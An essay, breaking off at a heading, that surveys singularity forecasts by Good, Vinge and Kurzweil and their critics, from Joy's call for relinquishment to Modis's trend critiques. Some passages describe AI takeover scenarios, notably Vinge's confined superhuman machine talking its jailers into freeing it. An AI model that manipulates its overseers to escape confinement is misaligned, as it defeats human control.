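# Critiques of utopian singularity forecasts and the darker visions of runaway AI

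## What Good, Vinge and Kurzweil predicted

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and drives change too fast for people to follow. Writers disagree about what would trigger it, how long it would take and whether it would be good for people. Most of the ideas that critics attack come from three authors: the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965; the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, whose best-known paper dates from 1993; and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in a series of books from 1999 to 2024. Some critics argue that no such transformation is coming, or not so soon, while others expect it to happen and to go badly.

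### Von Neumann's remark and Good's machine

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through a memorial essay, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend and fellow mathematician about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, a point after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing, though Kurzweil later printed the remark as von Neumann's own words, and it does not mention intelligent machines. In mathematics, a function comes arbitrarily close to every value near an essential singularity, so nobody can predict its course there. Ulam did not say whether von Neumann meant the phrase in this strict sense.

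*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, traces the idea of machines surpassing people to Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, usually dated 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good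 thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

Good gave no equation or rate, and his deduction leaves open how much better each generation would be than the last, a gap that later critics questioned. He opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early, so he was not writing a warning. Vinge included the proviso about docility when he quoted the passage in 1993, but Kurzweil (2005) left it out when he quoted the same passage in *The Singularity Is Near*.

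### Vinge's break

Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and smarter than people. Large networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users would count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. He thought amplifying human intelligence would probably be easier than building a mind from scratch, but he could not convince himself that it would be safer.

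Three of the four depend largely on hardware, and its steady improvement was his main reason for naming a date. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away. He was this specific because an acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for thirty years.

Vinge acknowledged that the hardware argument had little support. At a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, most participants thought computers were ten to forty years away from matching the raw power of a brain. A minority thought the largest machines of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the hardware might be ten billion times too weak. If they were right, Vinge wrote, hardware performance would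 begin to level off in the early 2000s and the singularity might never arrive.

Vinge based his picture of the singularity on evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, but people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments faster still would be as far ahead of people as people are of animals, and they would work on creating further minds, among other things, on a shorter time scale. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that simply ran faster "weakly" superhuman. A "strongly" superhuman mind would also differ in kind. He could describe that difference only through analogies, and doubted, for example, that a thousand years of dog thought would add up to one human insight.

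Vinge expected the triggering event to surprise even the researchers who caused it. He predicted that the human era would be over "a month or two (or a day or two) after that". In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) distinguished a soft takeoff, which lasts years and whose starting point people may dispute, from a hard takeoff, which has no obvious precursors and takes perhaps fewer than 100 hours. He listed Kurzweil among the writers who describe a soft takeoff.

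### Kurzweil's law and his dates

Kurzweil came to forecasting as an inventor whose work includes a flat-bed scanner and a reading machine for the blind. In the 1970s he decided that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, so he began to chart how fast the underlying technologies were improving. Those charts led to what he calls the law of accelerating returns.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that each stage of an evolutionary process produces the tools for the next, so its pace rises exponentially. Success also attracts money, he thought, which makes the growth rate itself rise. Any one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually exhausts its potential, but a new method then replaces it and overall growth continues. Kurzweil counted five such methods in computing since the calculating machines of the 1890 US census. He expected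 the fifth, Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip), to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow it. He also applied the law of accelerating returns to biological evolution and treated technology as its continuation.

The mathematics behind the computing forecast is simple. Kurzweil assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that this knowledge accumulates in proportion to the computing power they have. A quantity that grows in proportion to itself grows exponentially. He then lets spending on computers grow exponentially too, which gives what he calls double exponential growth, where the percentage rate climbs year after year. (The closed formula at the end of his derivation does not quite match: it simplifies to an exponent that grows with the square of time. His starting equation does yield a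 double exponential.)

Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing power to turn the curve into dates. He assumed 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, and 200 calculations per second in each connection, for a total of 20 million billion calculations per second. His curve reached that level for $1,000 around 2023, and the level of all human brains together for the same price around 2049. An error by a factor of 100 in the brain estimate would move the date by only about six years, so the forecast depends nearly entirely on the curve continuing.

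Kurzweil extended the same reasoning from computers to progress in general. If the pace doubles every decade, the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The calculation assumes ten decades at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times that rate, which adds up to 20,460 years. It is much less clear what a "year of progress" would be, or how anyone would measure one.

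Kurzweil thought AI would need more than hardware. In his 2005 book he expected the software to come from scanning the brain and copying its principles of operation, with good models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell a machine's conversation from a person's, by the end of the 2020s. His two best-known dates have hardly changed. *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, his summary of his 2024 book, repeats the forecast of human-level AI by 2029 that he first made in 1999. He gives 2045 for the singularity, a date that The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* reported from him in 2005.

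Kurzweil's 2045 event is the merger of people with superhuman machines. He predicts that in the late 2030s, robots the size of red blood cells will enter the brain through the capillaries and connect its top layer to digital neurons in the cloud, and that human intelligence will eventually grow a millionfold. As the e-Discovery Team's *Ray Kurzweil's New Book* (2024) points out, this definition explains the long wait after 2029, because the machines come before the merger. Penguin, his publisher, says in its summary of *The Singularity is Nearer* that AI will become superintelligent during the 2030s. By Vinge's definition, then, Kurzweil's timetable puts the singularity well before 2045, and comparing the two men's dates without accounting for this overstates the gap between them.

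Critics call Kurzweil's forecast utopian, but his 2005 book describes the coming epoch as neither utopian nor dystopian, and concedes that it will amplify people's ability to act on destructive inclinations. Yet the book also promises that people will live as long as they want, and in 2024 Kurzweil expected medicine to solve ageing within five to ten years. His confidence rests partly on how he defines "human". He wrote in 2005 that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological", because they descend from human civilization. By that definition, machines could take over without displacing humanity, but this doesn't address Good's worry about keeping them under control.

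### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

Much of the later argument concerns the shape of the growth curve. Exponential growth adds a fixed percentage in each period, so the doubling time never changes. The quantity becomes enormous but is finite on every date. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with the quantity. In the simplest case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. An S-curve looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The numbers below come from three formulas that all start at 1 and reach 2 in year 10; the S-curve has a ceiling of 10.

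| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 4 | no finite value | 3.6 |
| 40 | 16 | – | 7.4 |
| 80 | 256 | – | 9.9 |

The curves are indistinguishable from their readings for years 0 and 10. Even in year 20, the S-curve is only a tenth below the exponential, a gap that noisy data could easily hide, although the S-curve will level off at 10 while the exponential grows without limit.

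Of the three curves, only the hyperbola has a singularity in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil illustrates the word with the hyperbola 1/x, but then explains that his own growth rates stay finite and will only look vertical to people without enhancement. His double exponential has a rising percentage growth rate, like the hyperbola, but never reaches infinity. Vinge likewise said in 2005 that a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down and that nothing need become infinite there. The objection that nothing physical grows to infinity is therefore correct but does not apply to either of them.

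### Three meanings of one word

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who works on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that people were conflating three separate theses. He gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim.

The first thesis, accelerating change, is Kurzweil's. It holds that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In its strong form, change follows smooth curves, and a forecaster can date new technologies, including AI, with fair precision. Vinge's thesis, the event horizon, is that minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. In its strong form, predicting such a mind requires being at least as smart, so the future after such minds appear is absolutely unpredictable. The third thesis, the intelligence explosion, is held by Good and by Yudkowsky himself,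 and says that better minds can build better minds. In its strong form, the process behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, at the speed of transistors, until it reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, but the strong ones tend to conflict. A forecast of 2099 that extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts Vinge, because the forecaster would have to outguess a smarter mind. It also contradicts Good, because progress should no longer follow the old curve once faster minds take over the work.

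In 2005 Kurzweil forecast that nonbiological intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by 2100, and said he found it difficult, although not impossible, to look beyond the singularity's event horizon. He also wrote that his formula predicts an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve their own designs faster and faster, because they take over at the point where human thinking would have become too slow to sustain the trend. This account is coherent, but he gives no reason why self-improving machines should keep to a curve that people drew from punched-card tabulators and personal computers. He later conceded, in the introduction to *The Singularity Is Nearer*, that nobody can say with confidence what life after the singularity will be like.

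Yudkowsky's strong version of the event horizon probably also overstates Vinge's view. By 2005 Vinge was calling what lies beyond the horizon "intrinsically less knowable", which is a much weaker claim than calling it unknowable. For example, a spectator who cannot guess a chess computer's next move can still be fairly sure that it will win.

### Whether, how fast, and how good

The debate often conflates three questions: whether machines will surpass people, how fast it would happen, and whether the result would be good. A critic can accept a forecast about one and still reject a forecast about the next. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) make a similar separation, discussing human-level AI first, then a rapid rise far beyond it, then the consequences.

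Those who deny the first include the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that human understanding is not computation, and the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a computer running a program understands nothing. Vinge cited both as widely respected opponents. Searle's argument, even if sound, does not refute Good's forecast, because Good defined his machine by what it can do and did not require it to understand anything.

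More people disagree about the speed of progress. Theodore Modis, a physicist whose list of historical milestones Kurzweil used as evidence of acceleration, disputes the singularity and reads such trends as S-curves, which eventually level off. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, accepted that a singularity might come one day but thought the brain's complexity would keep it far off. Jeff Hawkins, an inventor who turned to brain research, expects a self-improving machine to run into the limits of computing power and only get a little sooner to the point people would have reached anyway.

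Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, accepted the technical forecast but feared the outcome, and wanted researchers to give up whole lines of work. Kurzweil rejected that remedy, but noted that when organizers paired the two as optimist and pessimist, he usually ended up defending Joy on whether the technology was feasible. Yudkowsky also expects an intelligence explosion and fears it. Vinge's view of the outcome depended on the speed of the transition. He saw many reasons to be hopeful if it took years, but found it very hard to be optimistic if it took days, since it would then resemble a natural disaster and leave nobody time to plan.

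## Essays that set darker futures against the optimists

Most of the early writers who feared the singularity accepted the optimists' technical forecasts but disagreed about the consequences. They made their case in essays, which can show that each step in a scenario could follow from the one before, but not how likely the scenario is. Adding steps makes a scenario more vivid but less likely, because each one might not happen. If a scenario has five steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance that all five happen is only about one in three.

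### The bleak half of Vinge's paper

Vinge wrote in 1993 of his "rampant technological optimism", but he also thought the post-human era could be "pretty bad". Human extinction was one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening. Drawing an analogy with the ways people treat animals, he suggested that a world of superhuman minds would still use minds of roughly human ability, as controllers inside machines or as components of larger minds. A few might only process signals. Others might be very like people, but so single-minded that they would be put in a mental hospital today. Perhaps none would be flesh and blood, yet they might be the closest thing to humanity left. The picture is coherent, but Vinge did not explain why a superhuman designer would use a human-like mind where something simpler might do.

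Vinge thought a ban would be futile. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids it ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought even governments in deadly fear of the outcome would not stop. But a government that believed the machine would be as dangerous as he described would have reason not to race for it. His argument works better for small steps that are each profitable and seem safe.

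Vinge also did not expect anyone to keep such a machine locked up. The engineer Eric Drexler, who had popularized nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule), proposed confining superhuman machines physically or building rules into them. Vinge compared a confined machine to a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers. The prisoner would get a year of thought for every 32 seconds of theirs, and would surely find some "helpful advice" to give them that would also set him free. Vinge argued that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would favour the rivals.

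Amplifying human intelligence instead of building AI would have its own dangers. Enhanced people might form a "rather sinister elite", and they would carry instincts from millions of years of deadly competition, which a mind built from scratch might lack.

Even the best case Vinge imagined troubled him. In it, people would become their own successors, live as long as they liked and treat those who stayed behind kindly. But a mind of fixed capacity would begin to repeat itself after a few thousand years, so an immortal would have to keep growing until it had little in common with the person it once was. Minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves would also undermine the idea of a separate self. Vinge concluded that the new era would be too different to fit the usual frame of good and evil. He was hardly a simple optimist, although he thought people could still influence how the change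 began.

### Joy's case for giving up some research

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recounts that his alarm began in a hotel bar in 1998, when Kurzweil told him that people would soon merge with robots. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, and the passage that troubled Joy most was a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy thought the killings were criminally insane but saw some merit in Kaczynski's reasoning.

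Kaczynski argued that people could become dependent on machines without surrendering power to them or having it seized. People would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until society was too complex for humans to run and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. If people did keep control, he argued, a small elite would hold it and would no longer need everyone else's labour. Joy found a similar prospect in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries to compete for matter, energy and space until biological humans could not afford to live. Moravec thought taxes on the robots' output might support people comfortably, perhaps for a long while.

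Joy added his own argument to these borrowed scenarios. He argued that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics can copy themselves, so a single engineered organism or tiny robot can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Building a nuclear weapon also took rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy expected the new technologies to need neither rare materials nor large facilities. Small groups, or even one person, could then do enormous harm with knowledge alone. Companies around the world were also developing these technologies for profit, so governments could not keep the work inside a few secret laboratories as they had with the atomic bomb.

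Joy worried about accidents as much as malice. Drexler had warned that artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust in days, a scenario that nanotechnologists call "gray goo". Joy's decades of struggling to make software reliable had convinced him that engineers overestimate their ability to design things.

Joy then considered how people might escape these dangers. Fleeing into space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow those who left. Drexler had proposed a shield of defensive nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the planet, but Joy feared that it might attack the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body. He thought shields against the other technologies would be just as dangerous. He concluded that the only realistic course was "relinquishment", by which he meant limiting the pursuit of certain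 kinds of knowledge.

Joy's case is strongest for biology. Pathogens already copy themselves, so an attacker would have to alter one rather than invent self-replication. The attacker would not need to produce a large quantity, but would still need the skill to make the first copy. The case is weaker for nanotechnology. In 2000 Joy thought a breakthrough to assemblers, machines that build things molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years, but nobody has built one. He also quoted two estimates of the overall danger, both of them personal judgments rather than measurements. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through".

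Joy cited the atomic bomb as evidence that research is hard to stop. Physicists began the project because they feared Hitler would build a bomb first, but they carried on after Germany's defeat, which Joy attributed mainly to momentum. As evidence that people can stop, he cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons unconditionally, because such weapons take great effort to create but are easy to copy. The international conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed. Joy wanted a similar regime for the new technologies, with inspection on an unprecedented scale, a code of ethics for scientists and the courage to blow the whistle.

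The precedent is less encouraging than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons convention and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme, and the convention still has no inspection system. A country can evidently renounce a weapon, but it is much harder to get others to do the same and to find out whether they have. Joy himself admitted that the commercial and military uses of his three technologies are hard to separate.

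### Kurzweil's narrower list

Kurzweil, who said that he had helped bring these dangers to Joy's attention, objected only to the remedy. Kurzweil (2000) pointed out in *Promise and Peril* that nanotechnology could not be cancelled like a single programme, because it grows out of miniaturization in every industry. Banning whole fields would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people, such as terrorists. A ban would also lead to deaths, because the same biology that could produce a weapon could produce treatments for cancer. Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski too, and agreed with him that the good parts of technology are hard to separate from the bad.

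Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. One example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, that nanotechnologists should not build anything that can replicate in a natural environment. Another was a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions. In a design called the broadcast architecture, each device would have to get its instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. Kurzweil also proposed regulation, defensive technology and computer-assisted police surveillance. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), he was by then calling the development of defences a race to which there was no alternative.

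Joy and Kurzweil disagreed less than their exchange suggests. Joy wanted to give up "certain" knowledge but never said exactly which, and Kurzweil answered as if Joy had asked to close entire fields. Kurzweil acknowledged that they both wanted technology to advance and differed over how broad the restrictions should be.

His test case was the computer virus, an artificial replicator that people had already learned to live with. He put the damage at less than 0.1% of the benefit from computers and networks. He conceded that such viruses rarely kill anyone, but thought this helped his argument, because people release them more freely for that reason and society would respond far more intensely to a lethal replicator. But even an intense response could come too late. Engineers study each new computer virus after it has infected some machines, and owners can wipe those machines and start again.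 The first outbreak of a lethal organism could kill millions before anyone had a defence. An average ratio of damage to benefit is also a poor guide to the worst case, which was what Joy feared.

Joy's argument against defences also has a gap, because he gave little reason to think that all defences resemble Drexler's planetary shield. The shield might be as dangerous as the thing it guards against, but a vaccine is usually less dangerous than the disease it prevents.

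Other critics attacked the idea that anyone could choose or enforce a list of forbidden research. The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, in remarks excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, observed that people still cannot decide whether cars have been good for society, yet Joy wanted them to judge technologies before they exist. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, an open reply to Joy on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil, called voluntary relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and coercive relinquishment a "frightening dystopia". Both objections also apply in part to Kurzweil's plan, which requires advance judgments and a good deal of surveillance.

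Kurzweil's shorter list is easier to enforce and gives up fewer benefits, so it is probably the better starting point. But it protects least against the most immediate danger Joy described. Kurzweil acknowledged that the broadcast architecture cannot work in natural organisms, because they carry their own instructions. His list also does little about machine intelligence. He asked who could be sure that robots smarter than people would stay friendly, but the bans he proposed all concern physical replicators.

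### De Garis and the war over building gods

Joy hoped that people would agree on what to give up, but Hugo de Garis, a builder of artificial brains, expected them to fight a world war over it. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) already predicted that intelligent machines would dominate global politics in the twenty-first century. He gave the full scenario in a later paper, which he wrote while directing a brain-building project at Xiamen University in China.

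De Garis calls a machine of godlike intelligence an "artilect", short for "artificial intellect". He estimated that the brain processes about 10 million billion bits per second, and that an artilect the size of an asteroid could process a trillion trillion trillion times as many. The supercomputers of the day were close to his figure for the brain but far from intelligent, so he admitted that speed would not be enough and that neuroscience would have to supply the rest.

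In de Garis's *The Artilect War*, the prospect of building artilects, or superintelligent machines, divides humanity into three camps. "Cosmists" want to build them and see this as humanity's destiny. "Terrans" oppose them because a superior machine might come to see people as pests. "Cyborgs" want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains. As household robots grow smarter every year, the debate turns into party politics, then sabotage and assassination. The Terrans realize they won't be able to stop artilects once the machines exist, so they plan to kill the Cosmists and Cyborgs first. The Cosmists see this coming and arm themselves, and the resulting war kills billions.

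The motive for a first strike is the most coherent part of the scenario. It requires only a group that thinks extinction is possible and believes its chance to prevent it is running out, not a hostile machine. But the three camps leave out people who would accept capable machines up to some limit, or who would delay building them, and those compromises might keep the peace.

De Garis supported his forecast with two weak pieces of evidence. To estimate the death toll, he drew a curve through the Napoleonic Wars (1 million dead), the First World War (20 million) and the Second World War (50 to 100 million), and extended it to billions late in this century. Three wars chosen for their exceptional size cannot establish a trend, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. He also asked audiences at his talks whether humanity should build artilects despite the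 risk, and they usually split about evenly, or 60 to 40 one way or the other. People who attend such talks don't represent humanity, and a show of hands doesn't measure who would kill over the question. De Garis noticed that most of them, like him, were torn, which makes them unlikely to fight a war over it.

### Lanier against the hope and the fear

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, thought that Kurzweil and Joy had both confused the ideal computers of theory with real ones. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) complained that hardware was improving exponentially but software was not. Software is brittle and "breaks before it bends". His old laptop had needed an hour to index its files for searching, and ten years later a far faster one had to run overnight. Many computing tasks take more than twice as long when the amount of data doubles. Some parts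 of a machine also improve faster than others, and large programs pile up old code that nobody dares to remove.

A machine that designs its own successor would need software that people had shown no sign of being able to write. Some of Lanier's colleagues hoped that such software would evolve. He replied that, in every known example, things that can change quickly cannot change very much. Germs soon become resistant to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to turn into owls.

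Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, described "engineer's pessimism", the tendency of people immersed in today's difficulties to miss the long-term trend. He recalled that in 1985 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could finish it in 15 years. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, which was far slower than hardware but still exponential. In 1985 a speech recognition program with a 1,000-word vocabulary cost $5,000, and in 2001 a much better one with a 100,000-word vocabulary cost $50. He also argued that complex behaviour can arise without brittle, hand-written rules, because programs such as neural networks organize themselves.

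Kurzweil has been mostly right on this part of the argument. Modern AI models learn from data, tolerate messy input that would stop a conventional program, and write working software themselves. Lanier's doubts about reliability have held up better, but unreliable software could either protect people or endanger them. Lanier joked that a Windows crash would save humanity from the robots, and seriously called the faults of computers the best insurance for our survival. Joy had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same experience. He argued that if engineers cannot make ordinary programs reliable, they should be wary of building something that might replace them.

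Lanier's other objection was moral. He wrote that individual people would be responsible for whatever happened, and that treating technology as autonomous was a self-fulfilling prophecy. He gave the example of Americans who borrowed money they did not need to improve their credit scores, making themselves stupid so that a crude program would seem smart. This resembles the slide into dependence that Kaczynski described, except that Lanier insisted people were choosing it and could stop. He was right that people remain responsible, but it doesn't follow that they remain in control. Vinge had compared humanity to someone who sets off an avalanche, and that person is responsible for it but cannot stop it.

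Lanier's own fear was that the rich would become almost a separate species. He reasoned that if software stays bad, treatments that greatly extend life will be expensive, and only the very wealthy will get them. Kurzweil answered that such technologies quickly become almost free, as information on the web had. The comparison is too simple, because copying a web page costs almost nothing, while a medical treatment may still need materials, trials and skilled staff.

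### Stories of the end times

Lanier also called the belief in a coming singularity an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world, and likened its sense of destiny to that of Marxism. Other sceptics call it "the rapture of the nerds", after some Christians' belief that God will take the faithful to heaven in the end times.

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) compared popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil in detail with early Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He identified three main features of the apocalypses: believers feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect purified bodies in which to live there. He found all three in the books, which describe the body as limiting how much people can learn and then causing their death. Cyberspace is the new world, which people enter by copying their minds into machines. Moravec and Kurzweil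 even hope to resurrect the dead as simulations. In their forecasts, the inevitable progress of technology takes the place of God's plan.

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci compared this with Japan, where manufactured objects can be sacred in Shinto. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. The contrast supports his claim that religious surroundings influence people's hopes for robots, but it has no bearing on what robots will be able to do. Geraci considered the books important whether or not their forecasts are plausible.

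His pattern fits some essayists better than others. De Garis called Cosmism a "scientist's religion", and Kurzweil wrote in his reply to Lanier that evolution moves in a spiritual direction. But ancient apocalypses promised that the good would win and that the outcome was settled, while Joy promised neither and asked people to change course while they could. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, nevertheless extends the reading to present-day "doomers", who expect a superintelligence to outwit and destroy humanity. He sets their fears beside a list of predicted dates for the end of the world. That record of failed predictions is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it is a poor guide to the danger from AI because most of the predictions had nothing to do with machines.

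The philosopher John Gray, writing in The New York Review of Books, also saw echoes of apocalyptic myth in Kurzweil, but granted that they do not by themselves invalidate an argument. His better objections are that Kurzweil treats evolution as progress towards greater order and intelligence, when natural selection has no goal, and that people whose minds merged would lose love, courage and much else that depends on their being separate. Vinge had raised nearly the same worry about his own best case. Gray left open whether the technology would work, so his objection to merging minds stands even if Kurzweil's forecasts come true.

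A political version of the charge concerns the people building AI. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres, a computer scientist and a philosopher, trace the pursuit of human-level AI to overlapping movements that include transhumanism, singularitarianism and longtermism. They argue that the values behind these movements have roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that racist, sexist and ableist attitudes survive in them. In their view, talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps companies evade accountability while their systems harm marginalized people and concentrate power. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which safety protocols can be developed.

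That recommendation does not depend on the history. Engineers can test a system against its purpose only if it has one, no matter who first dreamed of human-level AI. The history is relevant, however, to whose interests the builders are likely to overlook.

The usual reply to these readings is that the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true. Fear of nuclear war also resembles the Book of Revelation, but nuclear weapons exist. Still, a person's motives can be a reason to give their testimony less weight. If Kurzweil would hope for immortality regardless of the evidence, his confidence is weak evidence, as is that of a pessimist drawn to catastrophe. Readers then have to judge the arguments without relying on who makes them.

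The Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013) goes further, arguing that asking whether Kurzweil's vision is accurate misunderstands prophecy, which is valuable for what it reveals about its authors' view of human potential. That may be a fair way to treat a novelist, but Kurzweil published curves and dates that people can check.

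## Trend curves and the case against endless acceleration

Kurzweil bases his forecast on charts of past growth. Some show how much computing a fixed sum of money has bought over the years, and one shows how quickly major events have followed each other since life began. Critics object to his choice of data, his scales and his assumption that the growth will continue. The physicist Theodore Modis also made rival forecasts, several of which are now old enough to check.

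### Computing per dollar

Kurzweil collected 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and worked out how many instructions per second each could perform per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. He plotted the results on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. His points curved upwards because the doubling time had fallen from three years before 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by 2001.

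The appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), gives the formula he fitted to these points. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

This works out at one calculation every 28 hours in 1900, about 2.5 billion per second in 2000, and 10 million billion per second in 2023. The last figure was his 2005 estimate for a human brain, half the one he had used in 2001.

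Kurzweil's formula gives about 50 million billion calculations per second for 2025. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card launched that year, cost about $2,000, or a little over $1,000 in the money of 2000. It performs about 100 trillion calculations per second at standard precision and about 3,000 trillion at the lowest precision that AI programs use. It therefore falls short of the curve by a factor of 15 to 500, depending on what counts as a calculation. Computing per dollar has doubled every 15 to 20 months since 2000, measured from Kurzweil's figure for that year. This growth is still exponential, but it has not kept accelerating as his formula required.

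Popular versions of the chart mark the points at which a computer matches the brains of various animals. Piekniewski (2024), in *Singularity missed*, accepts the hardware trend but asks where those equivalences come from. Defenders usually reply that a mistake would only move a label a year or two along the curve, which assumes that enough calculations per second would amount to a mind.

Kurzweil found similar curves for computer memory, DNA sequencing and internet hosts, and wrote that his law applies to all technology. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson teased him for plotting anything anyone could name on a log scale. A plot of aircraft speeds would have looked different, since the speed record for a jet aircraft dates from 1976 and Concorde retired in 2003 without a successor. Kurzweil's claim is therefore more defensible if he limits it to information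 technology.

### A countdown from the origin of life

Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart goes back billions of years. Each point stands for an event, such as the origin of life, the first mammals, agriculture or the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how long it took until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line, because the gaps shrink from billions of years to a few decades.

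The biologist PZ Myers objected to the choice of events on the chart. In a passage quoted in *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011), he asked whether cows had also been on course for a singularity, since their ancestry contains similar branchings and kept pace with that of primates for the first few billion years.

Kurzweil had tried to answer the charge of hand-picking in his 2005 book. He combined 15 lists of key events, from sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", and got much the same line. The lists came from two articles by Modis, who did not think they could support that conclusion. Modis (2006) explained in *The Singularity Myth* that one list consisted of his own guesses and another had reached him without dates, which he filled in himself. Both relied heavily on the other 12. One source was an assignment that a biology professor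 had posted online for a class. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was the average of 13 others.

Even twelve independent lists don't fully answer Myers, because the people who compiled them were all describing a history that leads to people, and they could share that bias without consulting one another.

The log-log axes cause a further problem. The gap between an event and the next one on the chart can't be longer than the first event's age, because the next one has already happened. Every point must therefore lie on or below the chart's diagonal, and how far below depends on how densely the author fills the timeline. Modis reduced the lists to 28 milestones, which span nine and a half factors of ten, from 15.5 billion years ago to five years ago. With about three milestones per factor of ten, a typical gap is roughly half the event's age. A gap twice that size would hardly stand out on such a long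 axis, so almost any list with a few events per factor of ten will look like a straight line.

But the axes alone don't create the slope. If major events had happened at a steady rate and someone had listed them all, the gaps would be equal and the line would be flat. To get Kurzweil's slope from a steady process, people must also have forgotten or merged older events, which they probably do to some extent. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, considered this possibility after someone told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the internet. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber also warned that differences in how people remember recent and distant events might produce the whole pattern.

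Human population growth is better evidence that change has accelerated over the very long run. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment that the human population once grew by 0.001% a year, then by 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. This trend doesn't depend on a choice of milestones. But population growth has slowed since the 1960s, so a long acceleration can end.

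### Why the line always ends today

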